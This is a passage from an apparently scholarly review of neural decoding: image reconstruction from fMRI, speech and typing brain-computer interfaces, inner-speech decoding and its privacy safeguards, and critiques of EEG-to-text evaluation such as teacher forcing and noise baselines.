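The expression in square brackets works out to a list of numbers, one for each training image. Calling these numbers m₁ to m_N gives

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where y₁ to y_N are the features of the training images. The new recording determines only how much of each training image goes into the mixture. Whatever the person is looking at, the prediction is a weighted sum of things the decoder has been trained on.

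For example, suppose there are three features, fur, walls and wheels, and three voxels that respond to one feature each. The decoder is trained with a penalty λ of 1 on one dog, with features (1, 0, 0), and one house, with features (0, 1, 0), and the recordings equal the features. The person then looks at a train, which has some walls and prominent wheels, so its true features are (0, 0.5, 1). With a little noise, the recording is (0.2, 0.6, 1).

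For these training data, XᵀX + λI has 2, 2 and 1 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the recording by its inverse gives (0.1, 0.3, 1). Multiplying by X then keeps one number for the dog and one for the house, so the weights are 0.1 and 0.3. The prediction is

0.1 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.1, 0.3, 0)

The voxel for wheels responded most strongly of the three, but wheels are missing from the prediction because neither training image had any. The cosine of the angle between the prediction and each image's list, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is 0.95 for the house, 0.42 for the train and 0.32 for the dog. The decoder would therefore report a house, and a good generator would draw a realistic one.

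Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. A weighted sum can still be new, however. If the training data also included a bicycle, with features and a recording that were both (0, 0, 1), the same calculation would give (0.1, 0.3, 0.5). This has a similarity of 0.98 to the train, 0.85 to the bicycle and 0.51 to the house. The decoder would correctly identify the train without any trains in its training set, by combining walls from the house with wheels from the bicycle.

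The formula applies to linear models in which every feature is predicted from the same voxels. Using different voxels for different features, as Miyawaki and colleagues did, can make the predictions more independent. Shirakawa and colleagues suggest that more flexible neural networks may have the same problem, or a worse one, because they can adapt more closely to the training categories. They did not test this, since their simulations used ridge regression.

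### How much variety is enough

In those simulations, the researchers generated artificial features in clusters and converted them into artificial brain activity by multiplying them by random weights and adding noise. They then trained a ridge regression to recover the features from the activity and tested it on a cluster left out of training. They varied only the number of clusters, keeping the number of training examples at 500,000.

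With few clusters, the regression identified the familiar ones perfectly but never identified the new one, even with half a million examples, much like the skiing result. As the number of clusters grew, accuracy on the new cluster rose until it matched accuracy on the familiar ones.

In the simulations, the training data had to include variation in every feature, but not every combination of features. The number of clusters required for 50% accuracy on a new cluster grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. Covering every combination would be infeasible, since even 100 features with two values each allow 2^100 combinations. The flickering grid is a real example, with 100 squares and 440 training patterns.

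The simulations also made decoding easier because the artificial brain activity depended linearly on the features and had as many measurements as there were features, so in principle no information was lost. In real fMRI, some features may leave no measurable trace, and more varied training images would not recover them. There is also no list of the features of a thought comparable to the squares of a grid, so it's hard to know when a training set has covered them all.

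### What a pairwise score can hide

Many reconstruction studies report pairwise identification, which counts a prediction as correct if it is more similar to the true image than to one other image from the test set. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole cluster of images from training, this score often stayed above the 50% expected by chance, even where the decoder never identified the cluster.

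The train example shows how both can be true. The decoder's prediction was closest to a house but more similar to a train than to a dog, so the decoder would be correct in a pairwise comparison between the train and the dog. Similarly, the decoder turned a skiing photograph into snowboarding, but that output would still match the skiing photograph better than a photograph of a giraffe, a pizza or a bathroom.

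Shirakawa and colleagues also calculated what pairwise score to expect from a decoder that recognises categories and nothing else. Suppose the test images are divided equally among k categories. If the other image comes from the same category as the true one, which happens about 1/k of the time, the decoder guesses. If it comes from a different category, the decoder is right with probability q. The expected score is

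accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

If a decoder recognizes every image's category perfectly but chooses at random between images in the same category, its expected pairwise score is 75% with two equally common categories and 98.75% with 40. A score of nearly 99% is therefore possible without any information about which giraffe or which tennis match the person saw.

If the test set had 1,000 images, 25 in each category, the same decoder would always find the right category but then have to guess among 25 images, so it would identify only 4% of them. Under the normal-curve model, a decoder with a pairwise score of 99% would identify about half of 1,000 items. Both decoders have the same pairwise score, but only the second can distinguish individual images.

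Shirakawa and colleagues suggest treating pictures produced by category decoding as visualisations of decoded meaning, which could still be useful for communication. Someone who wants to know whether a patient is thinking of food or of a person may not need to know which plate of food. The objection is to calling the result a reconstruction of an arbitrary image, because the generator, not the decoded brain activity, produced most of the details that distinguish it from other images in its category.

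### From seen pictures to imagined ones

In all of these tests, people were looking at the content on a screen, but a decoder of thoughts would have to work without showing them anything. Naselaris, Olman and colleagues had already used an encoding model to decode remembered scenes in *A voxel-wise encoding model for early visual areas decodes mental images* (2014). More recent work has tested whether image generators can reconstruct what people imagine.

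The usual test is NSD-Imagery, an extra scanning session with the eight people from NSD. They memorised a letter for each of 18 items: six simple shapes, six complex pictures and six words for concepts. During the imagery trials, they were given only the letter and had to picture the item. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of imagery reconstruction, counts 432 trials per person, including those with a picture on the screen, compared with up to 30,000 in the main dataset. Because 432 trials are too few to train a large system, researchers train on seen photographs and test on imagined items. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025), for example, takes this approach.

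*fMRI vision reconstruction methods robustly generalize to mental imagery* (Kneeland, St-Yves and colleagues, 2024) applied several existing systems, including Brain-Diffuser, to the 12 items that had pictures. 266 raters looked at an original picture and two reconstructions, one from that item and one from a different item, and chose the reconstruction that resembled the picture more. For most of the systems, they chose correctly consistently more often than chance. They did about as well with imagined scenes as with simple shapes that the person scanned had seen.

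This test is too weak to support the word "robustly" in the title, because raters chose between two options, one of them correct, and a category decoder can pass that kind of comparison. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.56 between how closely raters thought the seen and imagined versions of an item resembled the original. They take this to mean that imagined reconstructions were on average more than half as similar to the originals as seen ones, but a correlation shows only that items reconstructed well when seen tended to be reconstructed well when imagined. The two sets of ratings could have any ratio.

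Automatic measures give a more mixed result. A later evaluation on the same recordings used four measures based on image-recognition networks, each testing whether the original was more similar to its own reconstruction than to that of another of the 12 items. The table gives the range across the four measures for Brain-Diffuser, where chance is 50%.

| Items | Seen | Imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes and an artwork | 74–84% | 64–74% |
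| Bars and crosses | 38–67% | 31–51% |

Scores for the complex pictures were about ten percentage points lower when people imagined them than when they saw them. The drop from complex pictures to simple shapes was larger, even when the shapes were on the screen. A score below 50% means that the shape was more like the reconstruction of some other item than like its own. The alternatives included both shapes and scenes, which makes these scores hard to compare with those of other studies, but the pattern fits the critique of NSD. Five of the six complex pictures came from NSD's collection of test photographs, while nothing in the training set resembled the bars or crosses. Kneeland and colleagues similarly conclude that a match between training and test images matters more than whether the person saw or imagined them. They suggest training on a wider variety of images.

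The iCNN method, which had performed best on unfamiliar shapes shown on the screen, had no clear advantage when people imagined them. It scored between 27% and 68% on the same four measures, even with up to 16 repetitions of each imagined item. Features that preserve visual detail may help little if the imagined picture has less detail, or if the fMRI signal during imagery is too weak to carry it.

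These experiments therefore show that decoders trained on seen pictures can detect something about imagined ones, with accuracy falling moderately for familiar kinds of scene. They don't test freely chosen thoughts, because a letter told each person which of 18 memorised items to picture. They also score each reconstruction against the memorised photograph, which *Seeing Without Seeing* classes as a proxy for the mental image. Someone asked to picture a beach scene may remember the sea and forget the umbrella. An accurate reconstruction of that mental image would score lower for leaving out the umbrella, while a generator that added one because beaches often have them would score higher. Scoring is harder still for EEG, because the four imagery datasets in the review supply only category labels and no target images. *AVID* (2026), a new fMRI dataset, prompts imagery with sounds instead of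 pictures, but the experimenters still choose what people hear.

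## Speech and typing decoders that build open language from a few units

The flickering-grid decoder could draw new shapes because it combined the outputs of many small closed-set decoders. English speakers likewise build every word from about 40 phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the *k* in "coat" and the *g* in "goat". A decoder that only chooses among phonemes could therefore produce words that were not in its training recordings. Researchers have tested this in people who can no longer speak intelligibly, using electrodes implanted in brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and larynx.

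### Choosing among words or among phonemes

The first of these systems to decode sentences used whole words as its units. Moses, Metzger and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria*, placed 128 electrodes on the brain surface of a man who had lost his speech to a stroke at age 20. He tried to say one word at a time from a list of 50, and a classifier identified the word with 47.1% accuracy, against 2% for guessing.

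Moses and colleagues decoded sentences by combining the classifier's probabilities with a language model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the ones before it. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. The median was 60.5% without the language model and 25.6% with it. Sentences that the language model generated at random had an error rate of 92.1%, so the language model could not have produced this result without the brain recordings.

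Fifty words can form about 16 billion six-word strings, so even this system could express sentences that nobody had planned for. But it could not produce a word outside those fifty, because it had no smaller units to build one from.

*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) used phonemes instead. The participant was a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Her electrodes were implanted in the brain tissue instead of on its surface. In a preliminary test, a simple classifier identified words from a set of 50 with 94% accuracy, but phonemes from a set of 39 with only 62%. Phonemes had the lower closed-set accuracy, but they cover the whole language, while the 50 words cover a small part of it.

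### From phoneme probabilities to a sentence

Willett and colleagues trained a neural network to output a probability every 80 milliseconds for each phoneme and for the silence between words. A search program then looked for the sequence of words that best fitted both these probabilities and a trigram language model, which had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and predicted each word from the two before it.

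Suppose someone tries to say "I need a coat". The sounds *k* and *g* are made in nearly the same way, and Willett and colleagues found that their decoder was more likely to confuse phonemes that are articulated similarly. If the network gives the first sound of the last word a 60% probability of being *g* and 40% of being *k*, "goat" is more likely based on the phonemes alone. But if the language model rates "coat" 20 times as likely as "goat" in that sentence, the combined scores are 0.4 × 20 = 8 for "coat" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "goat". The system displays "coat", and would do so even if the person had meant "goat". The language model has the most influence when the recording is ambiguous. If the network had been 99% sure of the *g*, "goat" would have won by about five to one.

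The participant attempted sentences shown on a screen, none of which were in the training data. Willett and colleagues report errors before and after the language model, so readers can see what each stage contributes.

| Vocabulary | Phoneme errors before the language model | Word errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 21.4% | 9.1% |
| 125,000 words | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| 125,000 words, improved language model | 19.7% | 17.4% |

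The network identified phonemes about equally well in the first two tests, so the word error rate was lower with 50 words because the list was shorter. In the third row, using a better language model on the same recordings cut word errors by more than a quarter.

The language model therefore improves accuracy a lot, but it starts from a phoneme sequence that is already about 80% correct. If phoneme errors were independent, a four-phoneme word would be entirely right about 42% of the time from phoneme decoding alone, while the full system got about 76% of words right. Some of the phoneme accuracy may also come from a prior, because a network trained on thousands of English sentences can learn which sounds tend to follow one another.

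Willett and colleagues also took the phoneme probabilities from the 50-word test and decoded them again with larger and larger vocabularies. Word errors rose at first but levelled off once the vocabulary reached around 1,000 words. Under the normal-curve model described earlier, accuracy would have kept falling. Most of the later additions are probably rare words, which the language model seldom ranks above common ones. But the test sentences used only the original 50 words, so the result doesn't show how well the system would decode someone who wanted to use rare words.

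### Decoding what someone chooses to say

In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) built a similar system for a man in his 40s with ALS, using twice as many electrodes in the areas that control speech. On the second day of use, with a 125,000-word vocabulary, its word error rate was 9.8%. With more training data, the rate fell to 2.5% and was still at that level more than eight months after surgery. The decoder also worked on words absent from its training data, although it was more accurate for words that had appeared often.

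These error rates come from prompted sentences, but the man also used the system to say whatever he wanted. Over eight months he produced 22,697 sentences in conversations with family, friends and colleagues. The system detected from his brain activity when he started and stopped trying to speak. He could spell out words outside its vocabulary, such as unusual names.

Nobody knew in advance what he would say, so Card and colleagues had to work out his intended words afterwards. They did this for 925 of the first 1,189 sentences by asking him, considering the context and examining the phoneme probabilities, and found a word error rate of 3.7%. This method is somewhat circular because it uses the decoder's own probabilities to establish what he meant. In one session, however, they checked all 43 sentences with him, and the error rate was 2.5%.

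This is open-ended decoding, because the man chose the content, the vocabulary covered nearly all of it, and he could confirm the output. But the decoder detects attempts to speak, not the thoughts behind them. Willett and colleagues found that consonants with similar mouth movements also evoked similar neural activity, with a correlation of 0.61 between the two patterns of similarity. They found almost no information about speech in the part of Broca's area they recorded from, although Broca's area is traditionally associated with language. Like the patient who answered questions by imagining tennis, the user has to turn a thought into a code before the decoder can read it, though speech is a much richer code and one the user already knows.

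### How much of English each system conveys

Open-vocabulary mutual information (OVMI) puts these systems on one scale by combining a decoder's accuracy with its coverage. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* divides each system's OVMI by the total information in a word drawn from the reference distribution, which is 9.77 bits for broad spoken English. The paper repeats the calculation for a 36-word clinical vocabulary designed for people who use communication aids, where the total is 4.30 bits.

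| System | Vocabulary | Accuracy used | Broad spoken English | Clinical vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, isolated words | 50 | 47.1% | 2.4% | 16.5% |
| Moses, with language model | 50 | 74.4% | 4.7% | 30.7% |
| Willett, isolated words | 50 | 94.0% | 6.7% | 42.3% |
| Willett, with language model | 50 | 90.9% | 6.4% | 40.4% |
| Willett, with language model | 125,000 | 76.2% | 72.0% | 76.2% |
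| Card, with language model | 125,000 | 97.5% | 93.7% | 97.5% |

Doubling the accuracy on 50 words, from 47% to 94%, raised the share of broad spoken English only from 2.4% to 6.7%. Using the larger vocabulary in Willett's study lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points but conveyed eleven times as much information.

The 50-word systems do much better on the clinical vocabulary because Moses and colleagues included words relevant to caregiving. The large-vocabulary scores barely change because those systems cover almost everything in both cases. A 50-word device may therefore be useful for asking a nurse for something, even though it conveys little of ordinary conversation. The clinical percentages apply only if the user never wants to say anything outside the 36 words.

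The choice of target can even change which decoder scores higher. Moses's isolated-word system and a decoder of words that people heard during MEG recordings both scored 2.4% on broad spoken English. Moses's system scored higher on the clinical vocabulary (16.5% against 7.3%), but the MEG decoder scored higher on a chapter of Sherlock Holmes (2.6% against 1.0%).

These are estimates from published accuracies, because the original studies rarely report which words the decoder confused with each other. Like Wolpaw's formula, the calculation uses the same accuracy for every word and spreads errors evenly over the other words. It also treats each word in isolation, so a word that a language model could have guessed from the rest of the sentence counts as much as one that could only have come from the recording. The 93.7% therefore describes how well the whole system communicates, and the brain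 recording alone may contribute less.

### Inner speech on request

Attempting to speak is tiring for people with paralysis, and some would prefer to say the words silently in their heads. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with implants, including the participants in Willett's and Card's studies. They first compared neural activity when the participants attempted to say, imagined saying, heard or read seven short words. Each word evoked similar patterns in all four cases, but weaker ones for inner speech than for attempted speech.

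The researchers then had three participants imagine saying sentences shown on a screen, and decoded them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of them also tried the 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates between 26% and 54%. Phonemes can therefore provide an open vocabulary for inner speech too, although with many more errors than Card's participant had when he attempted to speak.

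However, the participants still did most of what a speaker does. They had a definite sentence, knew when to begin, and went through it word by word. Free thought may have none of these features. It can jump between subjects, stop halfway or involve no words, and people differ in how much inner monologue they report.

### Thoughts that nobody asked for

To study free thought, Kunz and colleagues used tasks that encourage people to talk to themselves without being told to. In one, a participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, then moved a joystick in those directions. While she was remembering the arrows, decoders could tell apart sequences that differed in one arrow. They could not when she memorised only one arrow, or when she memorised the movements as a line drawing. The joystick movements were similar in these tasks, so the decoders were probably detecting words such as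 "up" and "right" that she was repeating to herself. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only during the movement. Each decoder chose between only two possibilities.

In another task, two people counted shapes of a particular colour on a screen. The researchers used a phoneme decoder trained on inner speech, with a language model that allowed only numbers and did not favour counting order. Because the decoder could output only numbers, getting numbers was not evidence of counting. But the numbers tended to increase during each trial, as they would if the person was counting, and the same analysis of imagined sentences showed no such trend.

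When Kunz and colleagues decoded the counting trials with the full vocabulary, the decoder produced an average of 0.45 number words for one person and 2.0 for the other, compared with 0 and 0.09 for imagined sentences. The signal was therefore still detectable without the list, but the decoder recovered far less than a full count.

In the closest test to free thought, participants were asked to think about something, such as a favourite film quotation, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced significantly more words after the verbal prompts than after the instruction to clear the mind, so it was apparently responding to some verbal activity. But the decoded sentences were "largely gibberish", with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers did not publish these sentences because they couldn't tell whether the output reflected what the person had been thinking. Kunz and colleagues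 state that they could not accurately decode complete, intelligible sentences during free-form thinking.

A larger vocabulary alone is unlikely to change that. The signals may be too weak, or the thoughts may not take the form of phonemes in the motor cortex. Kunz and colleagues suggest that decoding might remain limited to explicitly verbal activities, such as counting or recalling lyrics.

### Keeping private speech out of the output

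Decoders that Kunz and colleagues trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech at better than chance. Even modest decoding of inner speech is a problem if a device displays words its user meant to keep private. But attempted and inner speech can be separated, because attempting to speak changes the overall level of neural activity in a way that inner speech does not.

The researchers used this difference to train a decoder on both kinds of speech, labelling inner speech as silence. In offline tests, the decoder kept its accuracy on attempted speech and produced very little output during inner speech. For devices that decode inner speech on purpose, they tested a keyword that the user has to imagine saying before decoding starts. In one participant, the system correctly detected whether the keyword was present 98.75% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval extending down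 to 93%.

*Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex* tested a related risk, that a device might respond when its user is reading or listening. Its decoder had no false activations in two people over 63.2 minutes of attempted speech, reading and listening. This is encouraging, but a device averaging nearly three false activations an hour would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in that time.

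These safeguards protect users from accidental output. They offer no protection against someone who controls the software and wants to remove them.

### Typed sentences without surgery

According to *The 2026 PNPL Competition*, open-vocabulary decoding of speech is not yet possible without surgery. Researchers at Meta have had more success with typing, where the closed set is the characters on a keyboard. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 35 healthy volunteers with MEG or EEG. The volunteers read a Spanish sentence one word at a time, held it in memory briefly, and typed it without seeing what they had typed.

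The Brain2Qwerty decoder first estimates each character from half a second of recording. A second network revises these estimates using the rest of the sentence, and a language model that predicts characters then corrects the result. In the 2025 preprint, the average character error rate was 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. MEG error rates ranged from 19% for the best participant to 45% for the worst. The version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026 gives averages of 29% for MEG and 65% for EEG, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

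For the best participants, Brain2Qwerty decoded several sentences outside its training set without error, so it wasn't simply choosing from memorised sentences. But all the sentences came from a vocabulary of only a few hundred words, so most words in a new sentence were familiar. For words absent from the training data, the character error rate was 68% before the language model, compared with 38% for correctly typed characters in general. Some of that difference may arise because the unfamiliar words also tended to be rare. Even so, it suggests the system is much better at recombining familiar words than at spelling new ones, although its characters could in principle spell anything.

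The language model can correct errors or produce misleading text. One participant typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and the system returned the intended sentence, "El beneficio supera los riesgos" ("the benefit outweighs the risks"). Another person, recorded with EEG, typed "La presencia de los tipos impone los retos", and the system returned "La declarada de los celos eran a los actos". The output is real Spanish words and gets "la" and "de los" right, but it misses every word that carries the meaning.

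Brain2Qwerty receives recordings aligned to the keystrokes, so it might have inferred some of the letters from their timing. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG data with synthetic signals that kept the same alignment. Balanced character accuracy fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, compared with 3.45% for guessing among 29 characters. Timing therefore explains very little of the performance.

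When the decoder chose the wrong character, it tended to choose one near the correct key, which suggests that it relies mainly on finger movements. This makes typing a poor model for reading thoughts and limits the medical use. The Next Web (2026) points out that the system is meant to help patients who cannot type but learns from people who can.

Meta's second version, described in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), used ten hours of MEG from each of nine people, who typed 22,000 sentences in total. Its average word error rate was 39%. More data per person and a newer model have made sentences decoded without surgery partly readable, but the volunteers were still typing every word.

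## Text written by a language model guided by brain activity

Speech and typing decoders work with an open vocabulary because they decode units that people produce one after another, such as phonemes or keystrokes. fMRI is too slow for this. A storyteller can say more than twenty words in ten seconds, and the blood response to each word lasts long enough to overlap with the responses to many others. An fMRI decoder can still produce running text if a language model generates candidate words and the recording is used only to choose among them.

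### Proposing words and checking them against the scan

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) introduced this decoding method in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. Three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers used the scans to fit an encoding model, which predicts each voxel's activity from a language model's internal numbers for the words being heard. They then tested the decoder on stories left out of training.

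The decoder builds its text a little at a time, keeping several candidate texts as it goes. At each step, GPT-1, a small early language model, generates likely continuations of each candidate. The encoding model predicts the brain activity that each extended text would evoke, and the decoder compares these predictions with the actual scan. It keeps the texts whose predictions match best and repeats the process until the scan ends.

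Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, give the formula for the comparison. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the fit between recording R and text S is

log P(R | S) = constant − ½ (R − R̂(S))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (R − R̂(S))

where R̂(S) is the predicted activity and Σ describes how much the noise varies in each voxel and how far voxels share it.

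Suppose one candidate reads "I don't have my", and the language model proposes "phone" and "license" as the next word. Two voxels, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, measure (1.0, 0.2). The encoding model predicts (0.2, 0.8) for "phone" and (0.8, 0.3) for "license". The squared differences add up to 1.00 and 0.05, so the recording is e^0.475, or about 1.6, times as likely under "license" as under "phone". That is weak evidence, but twenty such pairs of voxels would give a factor of about 13,000 if their noise were independent. The factor would be much smaller if the voxels shared their noise, which the decoder accounts for through the noise covariance Σ.

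The decoder's vocabulary is open in principle, but at each step it uses the recording only to choose from a short list of continuations generated by the language model. If the storyteller says "I don't have my accordion" and the language model never generates "accordion", the decoder can't output that word, however clearly the brain activity indicates it.

### Scores against text written without a brain

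The decoder seldom recovers the exact words, so the researchers scored its text mainly by meaning. BERTScore uses a language model to compare two passages, so "the boy ran off" can score well against "the child fled". The researchers compared the decoded and actual words in 20-second windows.

Any two passages of English storytelling will be somewhat similar, because both will have people in them, probably an "I", and many of the same common words. To measure this similarity, Tang and colleagues had the language model write texts without any brain data and scored them against the real story. These scores form the null distribution, which controls for what the language model contributes through fluent English and a typical storytelling style. The text guided by brain activity had a significantly higher BERTScore than expected by chance under this baseline at 72% to 82% of the time points in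 the test story.

Antonello and colleagues later ran the same kind of decoder on three people who had listened to 20 hours of stories. Its scores for a whole story were 14.6, 14.6 and 18.7 standard deviations above the null average. Chance can't explain scores this high, but they are a poor guide to how much of the story the decoder recovered. Averaging over a whole story makes the null scores cluster tightly, so a modest advantage in each window becomes many standard deviations over the story. For the third person, the average was 3.7 standard deviations in a single window and 18.7 for the story.

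In the test story, a woman jumps out of a car after an argument and meets a stranger. When she explains that she is 23 and has no driver's license, the text decoded from the third participant reads "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". At the same point, the first participant's text describes someone getting a license so that their mother can send them out of the house, and the second's describes someone asking a friend for a ride. All three texts are about driving, but they differ on who can't drive and why.

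Other passages are entirely wrong. When the two women light cigarettes with their only match, the third participant's text describes a man filling a needle with blood. The second participant's text mentions a puff of smoke, but it comes from a pipe and follows a loud pop. The mistaken passages are as fluent as the accurate ones, so a reader without the original story couldn't tell them apart. Comparison with the null distribution can't show which passages are accurate either, because it is a test of the text as a whole, not of individual sentences.

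### Imagined stories, silent films and unwilling listeners

Tang and colleagues also asked participants to imagine telling five one-minute stories, and recorded them telling the same stories aloud outside the scanner. The decoded text was more similar to the right transcript than expected by chance. When the researchers used it to pick the transcript from the five, they were right every time, compared with one time in five for guessing. The decoder generated its text without access to the five stories, but the perfect score shows only that the text was closer to the right story than to the other four.

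Participants then watched short films without sound. The decoder had learned only from spoken stories, yet its text resembled descriptions of the films more than the null texts did. The decoder must therefore detect something about meaning that listening and watching have in common.

The decoder depended heavily on the person's cooperation. When Tang and colleagues trained it on other people's scans, it performed barely above chance. Doctrow's summary for the US National Institutes of Health, *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, adds that people could resist it deliberately. The decoder could not reproduce the story they were hearing if they named and imagined animals or told themselves a different story.

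This protection may not last. The experiment tested one decoder, and a more accurate one might pick up a story that the listener is trying to ignore. Methods for aligning one person's brain activity with another's could also reduce the hours of training required from each person.

### Feeding noise to an EEG-to-text model

A fluent language model can also produce decent scores when the recording contributes nothing. Jo, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), using an influential design by Wang and Ji. People read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while researchers recorded their EEG and tracked their eye movements to see when they were looking at each word. One network encodes the EEG for each word, and BART, a pretrained language model, turns these encodings into a sentence.

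Jo and colleagues trained this model on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each version on both. They repeated the experiment with two other language models, T5 and PEGASUS. None of the test sentences appeared in the training data.

Second, they varied the use of teacher forcing. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on those before it. With teacher forcing, the model receives the correct preceding words at every step instead of its own. This is a standard way to speed up training, but Wang and Ji had also used it during testing. The model then only had to guess the next word of a sentence that the experimenters were supplying, which a language model can do fairly well without any EEG.

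The table gives BLEU-1 scores, which are roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the true sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART | BART, given correct words | T5 | T5, given correct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 39.3 | 16.6 | 43.5 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 39.3 | 15.4 | 43.5 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 39.7 | 16.0 | 43.5 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 39.7 | 15.5 | 43.6 |

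Supplying the correct words, known as teacher forcing, multiplied the score by between 2.6 and 4.5, depending on the language model and the dataset. Replacing the EEG with noise hardly changed it. The noise result is especially damaging, because a model that had learned to use EEG should have done worse without it. Without teacher forcing, T5 did lose about a point when noise replaced the EEG, on both combinations of reading tasks that Jo and colleagues tested. That could be a trace of real signal, but they gave no confidence intervals, so it could also be chance variation in training.

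One test sentence said that a film was neither particularly good nor monstrous. With teacher forcing, the EEG model and the noise model produced the same string of words, which included "good", "but" and "one" in the right places. Without it, the EEG model wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the noise model wrote about a man who had studied at the University of Virginia. Both apparently defaulted to the kind of biography they were trained on. Sentences like these can still score around 14, because "a", "the" and "of" appear in almost any text.

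Teacher forcing gives the language model the correct earlier words, whereas a speech implant has to decode the earlier words that its language model relies on. Teacher forcing would not be possible for someone trying to communicate through EEG, because no device would already have the correct beginning of their sentence.

The experiment doesn't rule out that EEG contains information about words. Training with teacher forcing may itself make a model less likely to use the EEG, because the next word is much easier to predict from the preceding words than from a noisy signal.

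### What EEG researchers did next

*A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) summarises the rules that Jo and colleagues proposed in a follow-up for testing such systems. Under these rules, researchers should let the model write from its own previous words, compare its results on EEG with its results on random noise of the same dimensions, and claim to have decoded EEG only if the difference is significant. They should also report confidence intervals and effect sizes.

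Not everyone has adopted these rules. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several leading systems still depend on teacher forcing at test time, because without it their output isn't useful enough to evaluate. The developers of one of them, DeWave, said they used it to stop early mistakes from spoiling the rest of the sentence, although a usable system would have to cope with those mistakes itself.

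In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) tried to decode single words rather than full sentences. They combined nine EEG and MEG datasets, in which 723 participants read or heard a total of five million words in three languages. Their model outperformed earlier methods and could decode some words absent from its training set. Decoding worked better with MEG than with EEG, and better for reading than for listening. Scoring individual words makes it harder for a fluent sentence to hide a failure to decode anything, though the swap test in the silent-reading experiment showed that context can inflate word scores too.

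*Brain-CLIPLM* uses EEG to recover a few content words, then has a language model rebuild the sentence around them. The rationale is that a few words can convey the gist of a sentence, and a noisy signal is more likely to supply those than the full wording. This design also lets researchers measure what the EEG contributes before the language model writes the sentence. If the decoder recovers "film" and "good", the language model could write that the film was good or that it was not, and both sentences would look equally convincing.

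### Separating the recording from the language model

A comparison with noise shows whether the recording contributes anything, but not how much. Antonello and colleagues proposed a measure that leaves out the language model's proposals altogether. For each fMRI scan, they take the true passage and a large set of distractor passages, and calculate P(R | S) for all of them. They then find the rank of the true passage:

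LogRank = log₂(rank of the true passage)

LogRank is the number of extra bits, beyond those the recording supplies, that someone would need to find the right passage. If the list has 140,000 passages, identifying one takes 17.1 bits. When the true passage ranks first, its LogRank is 0 and the recording has supplied all 17.1 bits. When it ranks hundredth, its LogRank is 6.6 and the recording has supplied 10.5. Being fluent or likely doesn't improve a passage's rank, because P(S) isn't used in the ranking.

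In one person's data, the true passage ranked first among more than 140,000 distractors for over 30% of about 900 scans. Antonello and colleagues estimated that an encoding model based on GPT-1 extracted an average of 11.1 bits per scan, and one based on Llama-2, a language model about a hundred times larger, extracted 13.9. These averages are partly extrapolated, because when the true passage ranks first, the list is too short to show how many more distractors it could have ranked above. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to the other ranks and extended it cautiously.

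They also estimated how much more information a better decoder could extract from the same scans. When they replaced the encoding model's predictions with the person's own average activity over nine further hearings of the story, the decoder gained 2.7 bits, which were present in the scan but missed by the encoding model. A better estimate of the noise added 1.2 bits.

The passages still form a candidate set, and they differ far more than "she can't drive" differs from "I can't drive". The bits from successive scans can't be added, because scans two seconds apart reflect many of the same words. Some of the improvement from Llama-2 may come from context, as in the silent-reading experiment, because the Llama-2 encoding model used more preceding text than the GPT-1 version did.

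LogRank also gives a clearer comparison than the similarity of finished text. Antonello and colleagues improved the decoded text by using the larger encoding model and by combining the outputs of up to 50 slightly different decoders into one text that resembled them all. The average BERTScore rose from 16.0 to 23.0 standard deviations above the null. GPT-1 proposed the words throughout, so a better prior can't explain the gain. But the larger encoding model alone raised the score only to 17.5, and most of the rest came from combining outputs. A consensus text may be more typical of stories in general, and the null texts were not consensus texts, so some of the gain from combining outputs could reflect typical wording rather than a closer match to the story being decoded.

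Even the improved text is much less accurate than the ranks might suggest. The storyteller has no shoes and no wallet, while the text from the person with the 13.9-bit result is about having no job and no savings but being able to afford groceries. A scan can be enough to pick out a passage from 140,000 others, yet give only a vague idea of it when the decoder has to write the text itself.

### A description refined word by word

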